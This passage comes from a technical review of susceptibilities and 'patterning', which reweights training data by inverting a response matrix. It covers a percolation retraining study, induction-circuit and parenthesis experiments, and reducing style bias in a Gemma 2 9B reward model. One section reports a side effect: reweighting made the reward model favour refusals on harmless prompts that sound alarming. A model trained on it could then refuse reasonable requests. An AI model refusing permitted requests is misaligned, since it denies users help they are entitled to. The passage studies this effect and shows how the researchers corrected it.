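| Measurement | Posterior samples | Gaussian noise |
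|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Average variety of tokens per cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |

With Gaussian noise, the components' scores were much more alike, and opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated. The loss landscape therefore contributes information that random perturbations don't provide. But noise still produced 288 clusters, more than posterior sampling found in three of the five larger models, so a large number of clusters is not strong evidence that the sampling works.

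Removing the loss in the control also changed the directions in which the weights moved and let them move further in steep directions, which raised the average loss. Reducing the Gaussian noise until both sets of samples had the same average loss would show how much of the improvement comes from the shape of the landscape.

### A prediction tested by retraining

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used a susceptibility to predict which training data would help a network learn. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on percolation, a standard problem in statistical physics. Each site on a 16-by-16 grid is occupied with probability h, and the dataset keeps only grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. The network reads the grid one site at a time and predicts whether the next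 site is occupied.

The training data covered h from 0.35 to 0.6. The observable was the network's loss on grids with a particular h, and the perturbation was a small change in h. The overall susceptibility was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It approached zero as the network learned to predict well over the whole range, so it gave little information about percolation itself.

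Hitchcock and colleagues therefore isolated the contribution of critical sites, which are those that must be occupied for a path to exist given the sites the network has already read. This part of the susceptibility was positive at every h and largest at low h. They inferred that low-h grids make it easier to learn about percolation, and retrained the network on data biased toward low or high h. Networks trained on more low-h grids learned to generate connected paths faster, as predicted.

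This result is stronger evidence than agreement between two descriptions of a trained model, because retraining could have shown the prediction to be wrong. It supports using susceptibilities to choose data, but it does not test whether they correctly identify the roles of attention heads, because the observable was the loss of the whole network.

A second experiment used a network that predicts the motion of colliding particles. The dataset had no natural parameter to vary, so the researchers introduced one, h, by weighting each state x by exp(hψ(x)), where ψ is a physical quantity computed from the state. The susceptibility changed sign when the network learned to handle collisions. It could therefore be useful for monitoring training, but the shared timing does not show what caused the new ability.

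### Sampling, scale and outside tests

All the Pythia estimates used a localization strength γ of 300. In a direction where the loss is flat, this lets each weight vary by about 1/√300, or 0.06. The threshold curvature γ/(nβ), above which the loss substantially affects the samples, is 100 for Pythia-14M and 30 for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 10 for Baker and colleagues' transformer. These differences make it harder to compare the models' cluster counts.

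The number of samples also limits precision. Both studies computed token scores from four chains of 100 draws. Even 400 independent draws would leave an error of about 0.05 in a correlation near zero, and successive SGLD draws are not independent. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation and say the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

Cost is another constraint, because each component needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues put the cost of scoring all 384 attention heads at one checkpoint at around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Wang and colleagues have since estimated susceptibilities for the 9-billion-parameter reward model, using the adaptive sampler that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommended. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the method at the scale of leading models.

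Most of this research comes from Timaeus, an AI safety organization whose staff wrote the original paper, the studies of training and clustering, and the primer. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML accepted the papers by Baker and colleagues and by Gordon and colleagues in 2026, but peer reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments. The physical-data study came mainly from researchers at Australian universities and the national science agency CSIRO, although its first author, Hitchcock, had previously worked on sampling with Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus.

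The most relevant outside test concerns the related learning coefficient. Ji and colleagues also used their restricted sampling to rank the components of Pythia-1B by their learning coefficients. This ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by ablation on artificial bracket sequences, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They also found that samples far from the trained weights mostly reflected a trend shared by all components, which did not identify any component's role. Susceptibilities may have the same weakness, since their first principal component is also nearly uniform.

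*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that susceptibilities describe posterior averages, so they cannot show how much separate continuations of training would vary. Retraining on changed data is the direct way to measure that variation. *Patterning* (2026) makes such retraining possible by using the response matrix in reverse to choose data that should produce a desired change in structure.

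## Choosing training data by inverting the response

The response matrix predicts how a set of observables would change if particular training examples were weighted more heavily. In patterning, the experimenter instead chooses a change in the observables, uses the matrix to find weights for the training examples that should produce it, and retrains the network with those weights to see whether the change occurs.

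### From a target to a set of weights

Let χ have one row for each observable and one column for each training example. Suppose we multiply the loss on example j by 1 + αsⱼ, where the numbers sⱼ set the pattern of the reweighting and α sets its strength. By the covariance identity, the posterior averages of the observables then shift, to first order, by

αβχs.

To obtain a shift in the direction dμ, we need an s for which χs = dμ. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many choices of s work. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which disturbs the data least. If no row of χ is a combination of the others, the solution is

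s = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ.

For example, take two observables and three examples, and suppose we want to raise one observable and lower the other by the same amount:

χ = [[1, 0, −1], [0, 1, −1]] and dμ = (1, −1)

χχᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ = (1, −1)

s = (1, −1, 0)

With α = 0.1, the three examples get weights of 1.1, 0.9 and 1. The last example keeps its weight because it lowers both observables equally and so can't separate them. Adding the same number to every entry of s would produce the same shift, since each row of χ sums to zero, but it would change the weights more than necessary.

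Some shifts need a larger reweighting than others. To raise both observables by 1, the solution is s = (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), whose sum of squares is a third of that for (1, −1, 0). The singular value decomposition of χ pairs each pattern of reweighting with the combination of observables it moves, and the singular value measures how strongly the two are linked. Here the singular value is √3 for moving both observables together and 1 for moving them in opposite directions. The pseudo-inverse divides by these values, so shifting a weakly linked combination requires a large change to the data.

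This division is a problem when χ is estimated from noisy samples. Suppose a singular value is really 0.1 but its estimate could fall anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. The factor 1/σ should be 10, but it could come out anywhere from 6.7 to 20. If the true value is zero, noise can make the estimate a small positive number, whose inverse is enormous. Elliott and Murfet therefore warn that the pseudo-inverse of a good estimate of χ may be a poor estimate of the true pseudo-inverse. They recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is now a small constant chosen by the experimenter. With λ = 0.01, the same range of estimates gives factors between 4 and 5. The factor varies much less, but this combination moves only about half as far as intended.

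### Hastening or preventing an induction circuit

George Wang and Daniel Murfet introduced the method in *Patterning*. They first tried it on Baker and colleagues' small transformer, with a target along the principal component that separates the induction circuit from the other attention heads. For such a target, the pseudo-inverse gives the matching pattern of data, so each token's score on the component can set its weight in the loss.

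The tokens with strongly negative scores were mostly continuations of sequences that had appeared earlier in the text. In four versions of the experiment, Wang and Murfet gave these tokens a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models for each version.

With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated sequences more strongly. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with a weight of 4 often had three. All the modified models had a higher loss on the original text, and those trained without induction data had the highest. Removing the induction data also changed the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention affected more than the induction circuit.

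The results confirm that the scores identify the data from which the circuit develops. But the results are a weak test of patterning, because someone who already knows what induction heads do could find repeated sequences with a text search and expect the same outcome. Scoring the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

The same paper describes changes to the "spacing fin", the separate group of spacing tokens on the map of this model. Replacing runs of spaces and line breaks with single characters smeared out the fin in a retrained model, and adding long runs of closing braces produced a similar fin for braces. Wang and Murfet chose these data changes by looking at the map, without solving for any weights. The experiment therefore shows that the map changes with the training data, but it does not test the inversion.

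### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

Wang and Murfet also tried to influence which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data perfectly. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses was properly nested. The training data contained properly nested strings and strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but no strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, such as ")(". A network can therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of parentheses. Testing a network on the missing strings shows which rule it has learned, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

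Since both rules fit the data equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. Data that raise the coefficient of one rule should therefore make networks less likely to learn it, if SGD tends to find the solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet used the learning coefficients of the two rules as observables and measured how each of 1,024 training strings affected them. If the two rows of χ are uncorrelated and of similar size, the pseudo-inverse gives each string a weight proportional to the difference between its two responses.

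The strings that most raised the coefficient for nesting relative to counting were "almost nested", meaning correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Many of the strings with the opposite effect were "almost equal", meaning that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differed by two and the running count of closing parentheses was higher for much of the string. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new strings of each type, replaced some of the other incorrectly nested examples with them, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

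| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means a network checks nesting, and an accuracy near 0 means it counts. Adding almost-nested strings therefore made all 100 networks count, and adding almost-equal strings made nesting more common. Both changes were in the predicted direction, even though both rules classify every added string correctly.

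The predicted mechanism held in only one case. Almost-nested strings raised the estimated learning coefficient of networks that check nesting and barely affected those that count, as intended. Almost-equal strings should have raised the coefficient of networks that count, but they lowered it in all the networks, most of all in those that check nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for a linear prediction. This is plausible, since they removed about two thirds of the original incorrectly nested strings to make room for the new ones.

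People also did part of what the pseudo-inverse does in the theory. Wang and Murfet looked at the most extreme strings, described what they had in common, and wrote rules to generate more. On the almost-equal side, the most extreme strings were properly nested but hard to interpret, so they used incorrectly nested strings with nearly as large an effect. The experiment therefore supports using susceptibilities to guide dataset design, which is a weaker claim than saying the formula gives the right weights.

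### Removing a style bias from a reward model

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a practical problem in a much larger network. They started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model from Google, and trained it as a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. If r is the score that the model gives an answer, the loss on a pair is

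−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

which is small when the chosen answer scores much higher. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores, so it tends to pick up any bias in the reward model. Length is a common bias. In open preference datasets, the longer answer is the chosen one in 56% to 63% of pairs, and reward models amplify this into a strong preference for long answers.

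The benchmark RM-Bench measures such biases with 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the same style as the worse answer in the Normal split, and the less elaborate style in the Hard split. The unmodified reward model ranked 87.6% of Easy pairs correctly but only 42.4% of Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

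Wang and colleagues used the losses on the three splits as observables and chose the target dμ = (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard. The target includes a higher loss on Easy because a model that ignores style can no longer use it to get those pairs right. They drew samples from the localized posterior around the trained reward model, computed the response of each loss to each of 74,508 preference pairs, and applied the pseudo-inverse without the correction that Elliott and Murfet recommend. With α = 250, the weights averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.56.

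About 5% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, the experimenters swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. This departs from the theory, which prescribes a negative weight on the original pair. If the model scores the chosen answer higher by f, the swap pushes against that preference eᶠ times as hard as the negative weight would, or about seven times as hard when f = 2.

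They then retrained the reward model with five random seeds. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark for reward models. The last row uses a finer target with fifteen observables.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-observable target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
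| Fifteen-observable target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-observable target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 ± 1.2 percentage points (uncertainties are one standard error) and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0, so the gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17. The reward model therefore relied much less on style, but it did not become better at recognizing good answers. Its accuracy on Normal, where style gives no help, fell slightly. Overall accuracy changed by −0.4 ± 0.4 points and accuracy on RewardBench 2 by −1.4 ± 0.4.

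The effect also differed greatly between subjects. For chat prompts, accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, almost the same as on Easy, so the bias nearly disappeared. For code, accuracy on Hard barely changed, from 29.1% to 29.4%.

### Comparison with simpler methods

The closest alternative leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the internal features that respond to formatting. They generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used Markdown, the notation for headings and lists, and selected ten features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions. Setting these features to zero during scoring raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

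The largest gain in Sun and colleagues' main experiment was 10.3 points. Wang and colleagues argue that a fairer comparison is the 13.2 points that Sun and colleagues obtained on one model by selecting features from RM-Bench itself, since patterning also uses the benchmark. The difference between that result and patterning's 14.2 points is within the margin of error, and the two methods were tested on different models. For the model with the 10.3-point gain, accuracy on Easy fell by only 5.5 points and overall accuracy rose by 1.6, a better trade-off than the three-observable target achieved. Sun and colleagues' method also needs no retraining, but it requires a sparse autoencoder for the model and examples that isolate the bias, whereas patterning needs only a benchmark on which the bias shows up as a loss.

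Collecting better data can achieve far more than either method. Skywork-Reward-V2's developers assembled a pool of 40 million preference pairs, and the strongest model in the series scores 93.5% on Hard. Patterning is meant for cases where the developer has to work with the existing pairs.

Another possible explanation for the gain is that the method simply penalizes long answers. The weights were lower for pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer, with a correlation of −0.23 between the weight and the difference in word count. Wang and colleagues tested this by retraining with weights that depended only on length. Accuracy on Hard rose by 30 points, but accuracy on Easy fell by 41, so the model favoured plain answers over elaborate ones. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning in the same run.

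This comparison is inconclusive because the length-only weights were much more extreme. A pair whose length difference was one standard deviation above average received a weight of about −1.5, which reverses its label and counts it one and a half times. A weaker length penalty might have given a similar gain on Hard with smaller losses elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also ran the baseline only once.

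A comparison with gradient similarity would also be useful. With the sampler's settings of nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, the response largely reduces to gradient similarity in directions with curvature well below γ/(nβ) ≈ 170. Computing those similarities directly would take little more than one pass through the data. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 B200 GPU-hours for sampling and do not report testing the direct method.

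### A side effect on harmless requests

RM-Bench includes 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, for which answering is better than refusing. On the Easy versions of these prompts, the reward model's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. A language model trained with this reward model could learn to refuse reasonable requests.

Patterning assigns a weight to every training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They searched for pairs structured like the failed prompts, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was a non-refusal more than twice as long. They found 2,112, less than 3% of the dataset. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, and more than a quarter had negative weights, which trained the new model to prefer the refusal.

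Length accounts for about 60% of the reduction in weight. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56. The rest of the reduction is specific to refusals. It follows from the target, which specified a higher loss on Easy pairs of every kind, including those in which the better answer is long because it is helpful.

The experimenters then reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained with five seeds. The drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3 on the Easy versions and from 16.8 to 4.5 on the Normal versions. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, about the same as before, and the drop in the RewardBench 2 score did not change. This is good evidence that these pairs caused most of the side effect, since the experimenters changed only their weights. It also shows a practical advantage of reweighting over changing the training procedure,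 because a person can inspect the weights and correct them.

### A finer target

The experimenters also tried to prevent the side effect by specifying the target more precisely. They split each of the three losses into five categories: chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. This gave fifteen observables. In every category, the target was a higher loss on Easy, a lower loss on Hard and no change on Normal.

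Accuracy on the Easy versions of the harmless requests now fell by only 1.7 points, without any manual correction. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 ± 1.2 points overall, and accuracy on RM-Bench as a whole rose by 1.7 ± 0.4. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 ± 0.5 points, three times as much as with the coarser target.

This pattern suggests that the finer target overfits RM-Bench, which defines both the target and the main measure of success. With fifteen observables, the method has more ways to raise the score without improving the model's judgement. RewardBench 2 is a better guide to general quality because its prompts were not used in the calculation, but it is not a fully independent test because Wang and colleagues consulted it when they chose the targets and α.

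The finer target consistently reduced the weights of Magpie Ultra, which supplied 22,624 of the training pairs, and this may explain the loss. The pairs look reasonable, and their measured responses suggest that they help on most splits. However, they help most on Easy, so the method reduces their weights. Resetting these weights, as the experimenters did for the refusals, would show whether the reduction accounts for the drop on RewardBench 2.

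The method was more successful with OffsetBias, a source of 8,304 pairs built to counter style bias. These pairs tended to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and the method gave them above-average weights without using any information about where a pair came from.

### Reusing the weights on other models

Most of the compute goes into calculating the responses, so the method would be more practical if one set of weights worked for several models. Wang and colleagues tested this by training three other reward models with the weights from Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, from each model's unmodified version.

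| Model | Hard, three observables | RewardBench 2, three observables | Hard, fifteen observables | RewardBench 2, fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B (source) | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The weights worked nearly as well on the larger Gemma model as on the model they were computed on. With the three-observable target, they worked slightly better on the smaller model than on the original. A developer might therefore be able to compute weights on a small model and use them to train a large one, although the largest change in model size in this experiment was only a factor of three.

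On Llama 3.1 8B, the gains on Hard were less than two standard errors from zero. By comparison, suppressing formatting features raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points on a reward model built from the same base model. All four models trained on the same preference pairs, so if the weights only corrected an imbalance in the data, such as too many long chosen answers, they should have helped Llama too. The weights seem to depend partly on how Gemma models learn from these pairs. Differences in training could also have contributed to the failure on Llama, since its learning rate was five times that for Gemma 2 9B.

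### A direction without a forecast

Linear response predicts both the size and direction of a change, but the reward-model experiment was far outside the range where the predicted size could be accurate. With nβ = 300 and 74,508 pairs, β is about 0.004, so α = 250 makes αβ about 1. Linear response then predicts that the loss rises by 2 on Easy and falls by 1 on Normal and by 2 on Hard. These shifts are not realistic, because a reward model that guesses has a loss of only 0.69 and the loss can't go below zero. Wang and colleagues therefore used the theory only for the direction and chose α by trying several values.

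The changes were mostly in the intended direction. With the three-observable target, accuracy moved as intended on Easy and Hard but fell slightly on Normal, even though the target specified a lower loss there. The relative sizes of the changes were much less accurate, as the results for the fifteen-observable target show. That target specified the same shift up on Easy and down on Hard in each category.

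| Category | Requested shift | Change in accuracy on Easy | Change in accuracy on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |
| Harmful requests | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

The largest requested change was for code, but performance there barely changed. Mathematics changed the most, although the requested change was half as large. Part of the mismatch could come from comparing losses with accuracies, and harmful requests left little room for improvement because the model already ranked 97% of Hard pairs correctly. But neither point seems to explain the contrast between code and mathematics, since accuracy on Hard started at 29% for code and 21% for mathematics.

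A weaker intervention gave a better trade-off. With the target (4, −1, −2) and α = 100, accuracy on Hard rose by 9.2 ± 0.7 points, while Easy fell by 6.8 and RewardBench 2 changed by −0.2 ± 0.6. But αβ was 0.4, which implies a large predicted rise of 1.6 in the Easy loss. A proper test of the prediction would be to retrain with much smaller values of α and compare the measured change in each loss with αβdμ. When α is small enough, the changes should be proportional to it, and their ratios could be used to check whether the response matrix is accurate for a network of this size.
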